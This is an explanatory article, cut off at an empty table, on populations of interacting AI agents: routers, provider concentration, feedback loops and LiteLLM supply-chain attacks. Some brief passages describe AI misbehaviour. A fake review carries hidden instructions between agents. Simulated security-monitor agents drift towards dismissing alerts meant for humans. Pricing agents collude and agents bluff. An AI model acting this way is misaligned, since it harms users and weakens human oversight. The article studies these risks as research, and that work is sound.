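# Ecosystems of Many Interacting AI Systems: Routing, Trust, Coordination and Collective Failure

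## What an ecosystem of AI systems is

An ecosystem of AI systems is a population of AI systems that act for many people and organisations and affect one another through their choices, with no one directing them all. Its most active members are agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as calling tools, buying services or handing part of a job to another system. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A provider is whoever supplies a model, tool or service that agents can choose.

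Most groups of agents at work today still have a single owner, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. But agents with different owners have begun to interact, most visibly in shopping. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) described the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse. A few months earlier, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on a new service for payments between agents.

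### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a personal agent to book two nights at a hotel near a beach. The agent needs a language model to read a few hundred reviews, so it sends that work to a router, a system that chooses a provider for each request. An outside company may run the router, or the agent's maker may run its own using software such as LiteLLM's *Router*.

An agent then has to choose which model to use and which firm runs it. These choices are separate for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can host them. The service can vary widely between hosts of the same model. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to six open-weight models at competing hosts. For the same model and task, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and response times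 by a factor of up to 68. Llama-3.3-70B scored from 40% to 75% on a short maths test, depending on the host. Higher-priced hosts were fairly reliably faster, but the typical correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05.

Once it has a shortlist, the agent queries a hotel-search tool and then agrees on a price with a second agent, which acts for the hotel. The payment goes through, and the user may see only the confirmation.

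Each party wants something different. The user wants a good room at a low price, while the hotel wants to sell it at a high price. The agent's maker wants subscribers, and the router company wants traffic. The model's developer wants its model to be widely used, and the host mainly needs to keep its expensive chips busy at a profit.

One firm often plays several of these parts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the links among about 9,700 organisations, though the map leaves out private deals and is densest around the 36 large model providers with which the search began. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a flaw in one model update can pass along these links to many products whose makers had no part in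 it.

The last step is feedback, through which each transaction affects later ones. OpenRouter passes requests on to many hosts. Its *provider routing* documentation lists what the company measures about each host: the price customers actually pay, speed, how often the host turns requests away for lack of capacity, how often it fails, and whether its tool calls are well formed. These figures come from recent traffic, and within minutes they change each host's chance of receiving the next request. Hosts that perform far worse than the best still get a small share of requests so that the router can detect any improvement. One user's slow hotel search therefore slightly changes where another user's request is likely to go.

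### Ecosystem or team

A team of agents has one owner, who can set every member's task and stop any of them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines the usual arrangement as one in which a lead agent splits up a job, gives the pieces to sub-agents and combines their outputs into a single result. In an ecosystem, no one combines the outputs. If a million agents make a million hotel bookings, no one is responsible for ensuring that the bookings together make sensible use of the hotels.

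*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts these systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, as on a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, so agents must verify one another or do without trust. An ecosystem in the sense used here can be federated or open, since a marketplace operator sets rules but does not make the participants' decisions.

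The technical infrastructure mostly suits teams. The two dominant protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to find and call tools, and Agent-to-Agent, which an agent uses to delegate to others. According to *MPAC* (2026), both assume that a single principal owns every agent and is responsible for it. The paper proposes a further protocol for agents whose owners have no authority over one another.

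Whether a group of agents is an ecosystem or a team depends on whom the agents act for, not on how different they are or how well they obey. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents built on rival companies' models pursue common goals. It is a team because one organisation runs it and sets most of the goals, even though it looks like a small society. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, reaches the same conclusion about agents that formed a swarm on their own during an evaluation, because they all belonged to a single owner, however little that owner had planned the result.

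Two cases are harder to classify. In the first, a firm sells one shopping agent to ten million people. This is an ecosystem with an unusually powerful supplier. The firm resembles a director because it wrote the instructions and can change every copy overnight, but each copy acts for its own user, and the users' interests conflict. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two assistants trying to book the same accommodation on the same date for two different people. Reid and colleagues treat a vendor that runs an agent for a customer as jointly deploying one agent with that customer. By extension, a vendor with ten million customers is jointly deploying ten million agents with ten million principals. The classification would change if the firm started to decide centrally which of its users got the accommodation.

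Thousands of copies of one model might work for customers who compete with each other, such as airlines setting fares. This is an ecosystem, because the customers are rivals and nobody directs them. It is less clear whether it contains thousands of decision-makers or something closer to one. Each copy has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened, so the copies will not act identically. But Reid and colleagues warn that when many instances come from one specification, a single flaw repeats across all of them, in a way that has no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees. This condition, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, is called algorithmic monoculture. It is separate from ownership, so a population with many principals can still have very few ways of deciding.

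### Why testing each system alone is not enough

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use. In a small driving experiment it describes, one copy of GPT-3.5 learned the US practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another learned the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Each convention works where everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but following its own convention more skilfully would not have helped either copy. The failure came from combining incompatible conventions, so testing either model alone would not have revealed it.

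The experiment also suggests that monoculture isn't always harmful, since the similar models did better. Similarity helps when a task rewards matching, but it hurts when the participants need to make different choices.

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), twelve copies of a small language model played security monitors that either escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor record had arrived. When the model judged alone, its probabilities of dismissing these two alerts differed by 0.043. In the population, they differed by 0.28, in the opposite direction.

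That result should be discounted somewhat. The instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, so the experimenters created the pressure to conform. The solo gap depended on which answer the prompt listed first, and the gap in the population nearly vanished once agents could read each other's reasons. These caveats don't affect the underlying mechanism, which is that one agent's output becomes another agent's input. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) puts this mechanism at the centre of its approach. Members of a group face situations that the group itself has produced, and a solo test will include those situations only if the tester already knows how the group behaves.

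Populations can still be predicted. Magistrali and Shani recorded how often agents dismissed an alert for each number of earlier dismissals in memory, from zero to five. From those rates they predicted the dismissal rate at which the honest agents would settle if two, four or five of the twelve members always dismissed. The forecasts came within 0.01 of the observed rates. They worked because the data came from agents that were already interacting.

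### Feedback that amplifies and feedback that corrects

A small difference between providers can grow or shrink, depending on how agents react to what other agents have done. Two invented examples show both outcomes.

Imagine ten thousand agents and two translation services, A and B, of exactly equal quality. Each morning every agent asks two others, picked at random, which service they used the day before. If the two answers agree, the agent copies them; if they differ, it asks another pair. Say A starts with 52% of the agents. The chance of hearing "A" twice is 0.52², or about 0.27, and the chance of hearing "B" twice is 0.48², or about 0.23. If *s* is A's share today, its expected share tomorrow is

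*s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

That gives 54% on the second day, then 58, 65, 78, 93 and 99%. Within a week A has almost all of the market share, which is the fraction of requests in a period that go to one provider. If B had started with 52%, it would have ended with 99%. This is called path dependence, because the outcome depends on early events that need not reflect quality. Someone who saw only the final shares would probably conclude that A was the better service.

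Real amplifying feedback can be just as lopsided. Baronchelli recounts that in 2011, two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs that tracked each other, and the price of an out-of-print biology text reached $23,698,655.93. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a mathematical model and finds amplification in population size. If agents collaborate strongly enough, a large population grows while a small one declines, even though the individual agents are equally able in both.

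As an example of the correcting kind, suppose a thousand agents share two identical hosts, and each host's response time rises by one second for every hundred agents using it. At first 700 agents use host A and wait seven seconds, while 300 use host B and wait three. Each minute, some agents move from the slower host to the faster one, and the number that move is a quarter of the difference between the two hosts' agent counts. The split goes from 700 and 300 to 600 and 400, then to 550 and 450, and the gap keeps halving. At 500 each, every agent waits five seconds, and an agent that moved would only make its new host slower. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. There can be more than one, as with everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, and an equilibrium can be bad for every member of the population.

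The correction works here because only some of the agents move. If all 700 had left the slow host at once, the other host would have had a thousand users and a ten-second wait, and a minute later everyone would have gone back. OpenRouter avoids sending everyone to the current best host by choosing randomly among the good ones, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. It also briefly reduces a host's share of requests after the host refuses many in a short time.

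### Two frameworks for describing what happens

Hammond and colleagues give the most complete set of terms for how such populations fail. They sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common goal, as with the two drivers. Conflict is failure to cooperate when the agents' goals differ but overlap, and it includes exhausting a common resource as well as open fights. Collusion is unwanted cooperation where people rely on competition, for instance when pricing systems keep prices high together. Seven risk factors, which can overlap, make these failures more likely. The right-hand column applies each factor to the hotel booking with an invented example.

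| Risk factor | Meaning | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know what others do not | Only the hotel's agent knows how many rooms are empty |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | A router drops one host and thousands of agents change supplier |
| Selection pressures | Training or customer choice favours bad conduct | Users keep the agent that bluffs best |
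| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops | Two pricing agents keep raising their rates in response to each other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises or build a reputation | The hotel's agent cannot prove that it will hold the room |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents that pool their offers can work out every hotel's lowest price |
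| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes of attack | A fake review carries hidden instructions from agent to agent |

The scheme covers teams as well as ecosystems. Agents are most likely to have identical goals when one principal deploys them all, so miscoordination is largely a problem for teams, while conflict matters more when principals have interests of their own. But the two translation services fit none of the scheme's three failure modes very well, since every agent got a good translation and one provider still ended up with the market for no good reason.

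Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox economy is intentional if someone designed it and emergent if it grew through adoption. Its permeability is the extent to which it and the ordinary economy affect each other. A research market with play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. Baronchelli describes Anthropic's Project Deal, a week-long market in which agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. It was intentional but fairly permeable, since the goods were real. Personal shopping agents are emergent and highly permeable, and Tomašev and colleagues expect most of the agent economy to develop the same way unless people intervene.

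They concede that "sandbox" is an odd word for that outcome, because agents in an emergent and fully permeable sandbox are just taking part in the existing economy. The word is still useful because it reminds readers of the alternatives, such as a special currency for agents that would partly insulate their markets from everyone else's. But permeability is a collective property that results from many people's choices, and no single actor controls it, so a firm that isolates its own agents does little to change the whole. There may also be no single party that can see the state of the whole system.

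Both frameworks are more useful for description than for prediction. Pierucci and colleagues object that a taxonomy cannot determine which interaction rules are enough to produce a given failure, or whether the failure appears only above a certain population size. Schmidt Sciences considers this knowledge an unmet need. In its call, it describes the behaviour of agent populations as a foundational scientific challenge. It requests models of how capabilities and instabilities vary with a population's size, diversity and pattern of connections, because it expects market forces to leave part of this work undone.

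## Routing: how requests are assigned to AI systems

Every router has to choose a model before anyone knows how good that model's answer will be. Designers can handle this by writing rules in advance, having the router check a cheap model's answer first, training a predictor on past answers, or letting the router learn from the results of its own choices.

### The main kinds of router

The simplest router follows fixed rules. The maker of the hotel-booking agent might decide that review summaries go to a small model, negotiations go to a large one, and any request that fails goes to a backup. Such a router uses only the information its rules mention, such as the type of task or an error message. The rules are usually written to reduce cost or improve reliability. The router doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so if an update makes the small model worse, the summaries keep going there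 until a person notices. Crude rules are still useful as baselines for comparison. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software library with more than 16 routers, includes one that always picks the smallest model and one that always picks the largest.

A cascade sends every request to a cheap model first. A scoring program rates the answer, and if the rating is too low, the request goes on to a more expensive model. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is a well-known early example. The aim is to spend as little as possible while keeping quality above some level. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per request, the expensive one costs 10 cents, and 30% of requests move up, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents. If more than 90% move up, it would be cheaper to send every request straight to the expensive model. Users whose requests move up also wait for two answers. A cascade has the advantage of judging an actual answer,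 but it can't compare that answer with the one the expensive model would have given, and the scorer may accept a fluent wrong answer.

A predictor chooses without a trial answer. Its developers train it on past requests for which they know which model did better. They may learn this from tests with correct answers or, as with the 2024 system RouteLLM, from people's preferences between pairs of answers. For each new request, the predictor estimates every model's chance of success, *p*, and weighs it against the model's cost, *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the score as

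(1 − *λ*)*p* − *λc*,

where *λ* is 0 if only accuracy matters and 1 if only cost does. The router picks the model with the highest score. If a large model has *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, and a small one has *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, the router switches to the small model once *λ* exceeds about 0.22.

A predictor has no evidence of how a model is handling the current request. One trained on people's preferences may also favour models whose answers people like over models whose answers are right. Stakes can also be hard to judge in long agent tasks. In September 2026, the internet company Cloudflare released a predictor that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), practitioners have asked how the router keeps track of the stakes during a long agent session. For example, "Yes, go ahead"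 looks like an easy message, but it might authorise a payment forty steps into a booking.

Bandit methods learn from the outcomes of the requests they route. If a booking goes through or a piece of code passes its tests, the router raises its estimate of that model's success rate. To get the most successes over time, it must balance exploitation (using the model that looks best) with exploration (trying others in case they are better). A bandit router gets no information about how another model would have done on the same request. It also needs a measure of success, which is easy to get for code and hard to get for travel advice.

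Commercial routers mix these methods. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, updated in November 2026, first applies fixed rules to remove models that can't serve the request, for example because they don't accept images. A predictor then ranks the rest based on whether the customer asked for quality, low cost or a balance of the two.

### How well routers perform

The best routers slightly outperform the best single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers under the same conditions. With a pool of 13 leading models, the top routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others didn't match it at any price. OpenRouter's automatic router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from its own pool of models. Newer models have since replaced those tested,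 so the ranking of products may be out of date.

Better routing could in principle gain much more. Researchers measure the possible gain with an "oracle", an imaginary router that has every model's result and picks a correct answer whenever one exists. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the averages from Li and colleagues' other test, which used 20 small models. Random choice scored 48.79%, the best single model 68.01%, the best router 71.94% and the oracle 91.64%. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.10%. Routers therefore seem to get most of their advantage from recognising the subject, such as maths or programming, and little from telling one maths question from another.

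Lu and colleagues found the same ceiling with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best routers differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and even the best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle. A very simple method, which picks whatever model worked on similar past requests, had the second-best average. The researchers attribute the ceiling to routers mostly learning which models are strong in general. This does not work for requests that only a few models can answer. On their own benchmark, requests that at most three of the nine models got right were 14% of the total but accounted for about 65% of the gap to the oracle.

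Lucky guesses among the nine models explain little of the oracle's high score. When Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times and took the majority result, the score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Thirteen times as many training examples, larger text encoders and further tuning together improved the routers by an average of only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see the beginning of each model's answer, which would make predictors more like cascades.

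Customers mostly buy routers to save money, so a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. InfoQ reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, Cloudflare's router had a success rate ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. If the large model cost 30 cents per task and the router 10 cents, the router would save $20 on a hundred tasks but cause ten more failures. It would save money overall only if a failure cost less than $2 on average, which is plausible for a review summary but not for a hotel payment.

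### How a router gets stuck on the worse model

Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of requests and model B on 70%. A new router tries each model once, then always uses the one with the better average. There is a 6% chance (0.2 × 0.3) that both fail, which leaves their averages tied. There is a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7) that A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0, and B's average may fall but can never reach 0 after one success, so the router never returns to A.

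The risk is higher than 14%. Both models succeed on their first try 56% of the time. If the router then picks A again and A fails, A's average drops to one half. There is a four-in-seven chance that B's average never falls that low. This adds 0.56 × 0.2 × 4/7, or 6.4 percentage points.

Suppose a thousand people each run such a router independently. Counting only the first path, about 140 of them end up stranded on B. If all thousand share one router, there is a 14% chance that everyone is stranded and an 86% chance that nobody is. The expected number of stranded users is 140 either way. But with separate routers, stranded users can discover the problem by comparing results with their neighbours, most of whom use A. With a shared router that has settled on B, no one has recent results from A to compare.

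The router can escape this trap if it keeps exploring, for example by sending one request in twenty to whichever model has the lower average. A router stuck on B will then test A again. Three successes in a row, which have a 51% chance, raise A's average from 0 to 0.75, above B's long-run average of 0.7. If the first tests go badly, the router keeps testing A, and A's average gradually approaches 0.8.

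Once the router has settled on A, it still sends 50 of every 1,000 requests to B for exploration. This causes about five extra failures, compared with about a hundred if the router were stuck sending every request to B.

A shared router also learns much faster. It takes about 150 tries of each model to tell an 80% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence. If one request in twenty is used as a test, this requires 3,000 requests, or five months for a person who sends 20 a day. A shared router that handles a million requests a day needs about four minutes. Sharing a router is therefore probably better than using separate ones if the router explores, but more dangerous if it doesn't.

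Some bandit methods explore less as evidence builds up. They add a bonus to each model's average score, shrink the bonus each time that model is tested, and choose the model with the highest total. LinUCB, one such method that also considers the features of the request, averaged 74.7% in Lu and colleagues' comparison, while the best router averaged 77.0%. But the main reason to keep learning is that models and hosts change, so a fixed set of questions is a poor test of LinUCB, and it would be a mistake to stop exploring altogether. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, point out that routers that learn from feedback are path-dependent.

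When a router tests an AI system on a user's request, that user risks a worse answer, while later users benefit from what the router learns. Each user would therefore prefer that the router explore with other people's requests. A router company can require all its customers to share the risk, which a thousand separate routers can't do. But it could also use "exploration" as an excuse for sending requests wherever it likes.

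### Whose interests the router serves

Some routers are exclusive to one developer's models. ChatGPT's automatic switching, introduced with GPT-5, chooses only among OpenAI's models. Open routers offer models from many developers. Conflicts of interest are most serious when a company that runs an open router also owns one of the models it offers.

*Expert Routing and Self-Preferencing on AI Platforms* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. A platform can answer a request with its own model, or it can pay an outside firm a price *w* to answer it. Requests vary in difficulty, *θ*, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The outside model is better by *q* + *δθ*, so its advantage is largest on hard requests. The platform also gets a private benefit *b* from using its own model, for instance because it keeps the data. It therefore sends a request outside only if

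*q* + *δθ* ≥ *w* + *b*.

When *q* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.5, *w* = 0.3 and the platform's bias *b* is 0, the platform sends every request with a difficulty above 0.4 to the outside firm, which is 60% of requests. If *b* is 0.1, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and the outside firm's share falls to 40%. The paper calls this a tax on outside expertise, because the bias affects the platform's choice in the same way as a higher price.

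The paper also assumes that providers improve as they receive more requests. In the second period, the outside model's quality is *q* + *λD*, where *D* is its share of requests in the first. With *λ* = 0.1, the outside firm's share grows to 72% under a neutral router and 48% under the biased one, so the gap widens from 20 points to 24. This calculation holds the price and starting quality fixed. In the paper's full solution, bias also leads the outside firm to invest less from the start.

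Even with *b* = 0, the platform sends too few requests to the outside firm, because the price it pays includes that firm's profit margin and it has no reason to care what the firm would learn from the traffic. A neutrality rule would therefore solve only part of the problem. These results come from the model's assumptions, not from data, and the model omits an important check on the platform by assuming that users can't switch to another router.

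If a provider paid the router a fee for each request, the fee would also act like *b* for that provider's model, which could then receive requests that another model would have answered better. A router that charges its users nothing must eventually start charging them or earn its money elsewhere. Ramp, a finance company, offers free routing through 2026, though an introductory offer isn't evidence of bias.

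Integrated routers have some advantages over independent ones. With prompt caching, a provider stores the work it has already done on a conversation so that the next step is faster and cheaper, but a router that switches models loses this benefit. At each step of a long agent task, Microsoft's router estimates whether the last model's cache is likely to still be available, and it may stay with that model if the expected quality is comparable. A company that hosts the models is well placed to make this estimate, and it can also use its own model without paying another company's profit margin. Independent routers can fail because of details that only the provider controls. LiteLLM (2026) reports that in February 2026 some follow-up requests to OpenAI failed after LiteLLM's software moved them between accounts, because OpenAI's encrypted reasoning records worked only for the organisation that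 had created them.

But outsiders can't always tell efficient routing from favouritism. If Microsoft's router keeps a conversation on one of Microsoft's own models, it might be doing so to reuse the cache or because Microsoft owns the model. Microsoft identifies the model behind each answer and lets customers limit the pool of models, so they can run the same tasks with and without Microsoft's models and compare the results. Being able to make this comparison seems a more useful safeguard than a promise of neutrality.

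Providers can also exploit whatever a router fails to measure. OpenRouter collects figures on hosts' price, speed and reliability, but not on whether their answers are correct. A host could therefore gain traffic by compressing a model, which makes it faster and cheaper but somewhat less accurate. The large differences in accuracy that He and colleagues found between hosts of the same model are consistent with this, but don't prove that any host did it on purpose. A developer could also train its model on the public tests that predictors learn from. Because Microsoft's router reads tool definitions before it chooses a model, a tool maker could in principle word a definition so that requests look harder and go to a more expensive model.

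Open routing also needs providers that are willing to take part. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company likely to be bought by a rival. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want the law to forbid such cut-offs, along with unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. Their proposal would help open routers keep offering a full range of models, but it applies to the companies that sell models, so it wouldn't stop an independent router from ranking those models unfairly.

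### The routing business in 2026

Routing became a large business in 2026, mainly because companies wanted to reduce their AI bills. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) noted that investors had reportedly valued it at $1.3 billion only months earlier, and Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* later put the price at more than $8 billion. OpenRouter (2026) said it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day, from over 400 models. It also promised to keep treating all models equally under any parent company, which is easier under Stripe because Stripe doesn't develop models.

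Large technology companies are also building routers. Meta is reportedly working on a competitor named Switchboard, and Microsoft's router now covers more than 40 models. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes savings on the company's own automated code reviews, but they came from caching and routing together. 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese article based largely on reporting by The Information, mentions that the software company Palantir saved 97% in one case by replacing GPT-5.1 with the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. That figure is even harder to interpret, because a saving of that size mostly shows that the first model was far too expensive for the job.

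According to the same article, OpenRouter's automatic router picked Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time. Another company, Not Diamond, supplies the routing technology, so customers who let OpenRouter choose a model are also relying on Not Diamond.

Routing has put pressure on the leading AI companies. Axios reported that the five most popular models on OpenRouter in August all had open weights, and none of Anthropic's was in the top ten. Those rankings cover only people who chose to use a router, and a company that only wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Still, the leading companies cut prices to win back customers, and average token costs fell sharply after a peak in mid-May. Axios concludes that routing turns models into commodities. The head of Factory AI, a routing company, is less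 worried for the model makers because routers also bring their models to more users.

### When the router itself fails

LiteLLM, whose software lets companies run their own routers, has published unusually detailed accounts of its failures. In July 2026, two versions of the software broke prompt caching for people using Anthropic's coding tool through Amazon. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that could reuse earlier work fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. All the answers were still correct, so the problem showed up only in the cache statistics and the bill.

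In September a fault in the retry system, which is meant to protect customers from failing providers, helped take down one customer's routers. A provider kept failing and the software kept retrying, as it should, but its record of the failed attempts roughly doubled in size with each retry. Because a database was also unreachable, the software wrote out the whole record for every request until the servers ran out of memory.

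Attackers have compromised the routing software LiteLLM twice. Routing software is an attractive target because it often holds a company's passwords and access keys for many AI providers. On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. By 30 March, LiteLLM had announced a clean version from a new release system with stronger checks (*Security Update*, 2026).

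The new system failed in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the second attack to a master key in a file that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and released a version that stole passwords and keys. That version stayed on the main Python download site for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Checking the release's signature would not have protected anyone, because LiteLLM's own system had built and signed it.

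## How traffic concentrates on a few providers

The attacks on LiteLLM reached so many companies because so many had chosen it as their routing software. Models, hosts, tools and the products that agents buy can become just as dominant. A provider may dominate because it is the best, because its users copied each other, or because their agents all run on models that tend to pick the same options.

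### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of providers' percentage market shares. If three providers have 50%, 30% and 20%, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large providers extra weight, so the biggest one here has half the traffic but contributes about two thirds of the index. When *n* providers have equal shares, the HHI is 10,000/*n*, so a market at 3,800 is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal providers. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

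The HHI depends on the period over which shares are measured. If every agent uses host A on odd days and host B on even days, the HHI is 10,000 on any single day but 5,000 over a month. Kim and colleagues calculate shares over a sliding window, which shows when a model loses almost all its traffic and then recovers. But short windows contain few requests, so chance alone makes the market look more concentrated than it is. If 50 requests go at random to 20 equal providers, the expected HHI is about 690 instead of 500.

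Concentration also depends on which providers compete with each other. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) collected 2,430 answers from Anthropic's coding agent to questions such as "i need a database, what should i use". Among libraries that connect a program to its database, none got more than 35% of the picks. But these libraries don't all compete, because a JavaScript project can't use a Python library. In the JavaScript project, the newest model tested, Opus 4.6, picked Drizzle every time.

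### Three causes behind the same number

Three markets can each have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and therefore the same Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 3,800, for different reasons. In the first, the leading provider gives better answers. In the second, all the providers are equally good, but users copy each other. In the third, the providers are also equally good, but most agents run on one model, which tends to pick the leader because of how the leader describes itself.

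Restarting these markets repeatedly would show why one provider dominates. If it were better than the others, it would win almost every time. If agents copied each other, the winner would depend on who got ahead early. If the agents shared a model that favoured one provider, that provider would win every time until someone replaced the model. A shared preference can also concentrate traffic on the first day, while copying takes time to build up a lead.

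Most markets mix all three causes. Nobody can restart a real market, but a model update is a useful substitute. If shares change when agents switch to a new model and the products stay the same, the old shares can't have come from quality alone.

### How popularity reinforces itself

The simplest model of self-reinforcing popularity is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another of the same colour. If red stands for provider A and blue for provider B, and A has received *a* requests and B has received *b*, the chance that the next request goes to A is

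(1 + *a*) / (2 + *a* + *b*).

Three reds in a row, which have a one-in-four chance, raise the chance of another red to 80%. The share eventually settles because one more ball barely changes the mix among thousands, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The first draw moves A's expected final share from one half to either one third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An established market is much harder to move. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A's final share will be between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

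In the urn, a provider's chance of being chosen is proportional to its past use. Feedback was stronger for the two translation services described earlier, where a service's chance rose with the square of its share. If the chance rises less than proportionally, for instance with the square root of past use, early leads shrink and equal providers end up with equal shares.

Shopping agents provide some evidence of how strong this feedback is. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shop with eight products per page and randomly varied prices, positions, ratings and numbers of reviews. They estimate that a product's relative chance of being chosen rises with its number of reviews to the power of 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Because all three powers are below 1, reviews alone wouldn't let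 one of several otherwise equal products take over the market.

Reviews would still magnify real advantages. Suppose agents would buy one product *q* times as often as another if both had the same number of reviews, and suppose reviews accumulate in proportion to sales. If *β* is the power, the long-run sales ratio *r* must satisfy *r* = *q* × *r*^*β*, which gives

*r* = *q*^(1/(1 − *β*)).

A product that is twice as attractive would end up with about 3 times its rival's sales among Claude's shoppers and about 14 times among GPT-4.1's. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the range of reviews in the experiment, but it shows how popularity can turn a difference in quality into a much larger difference in sales.

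In a 1989 article on competing technologies, the economist Brian Arthur gave a different reason why early leads grow. Some products have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people use them. Suppose customers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer A or B. Customers get 2 extra points of value from the product they prefer, and each earlier customer adds 0.1 points to a product's value. Once A is more than 20 customers ahead, everyone chooses A from then on, including people who prefer B. It takes a little over 400 customers on average for one product to get that far ahead, and which one does is random. Arthur pointed out that the winner may be the product that would have been worse if both had become widely used.

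AI providers have several sources of increasing returns. Some learn from the requests they receive, and a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training more widely. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, identify large economies of scale and scope in foundation models and warn that the market could tip towards a few firms. Benefits that rivals share equally, such as published prompts that work just as well on their models, don't have this effect.

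### When a new model arrives late

Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 10 users and seven models. Each model first answered 500 factual questions to get a benchmark score. Then, at every step of the simulation, five of the users asked one question each. They usually chose a model that had worked well for them, occasionally tried another, and updated their preferences based on whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100.

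In one scenario the strongest model, Qwen3, joined late, and the HHI rose from 1,941 to 2,430. In the other, DeepSeek V3.2, an average model, joined a market that Qwen3 already led, and the HHI rose from 3,177 to 3,789. The table compares each model's share over the last 100 steps with the share it would have had if shares were proportional to scores.

| Model | Benchmark score | Share in proportion to score (%) | Share when Qwen3 joined late (%) | Share when DeepSeek joined late (%) |
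|---|---|---|---|---|
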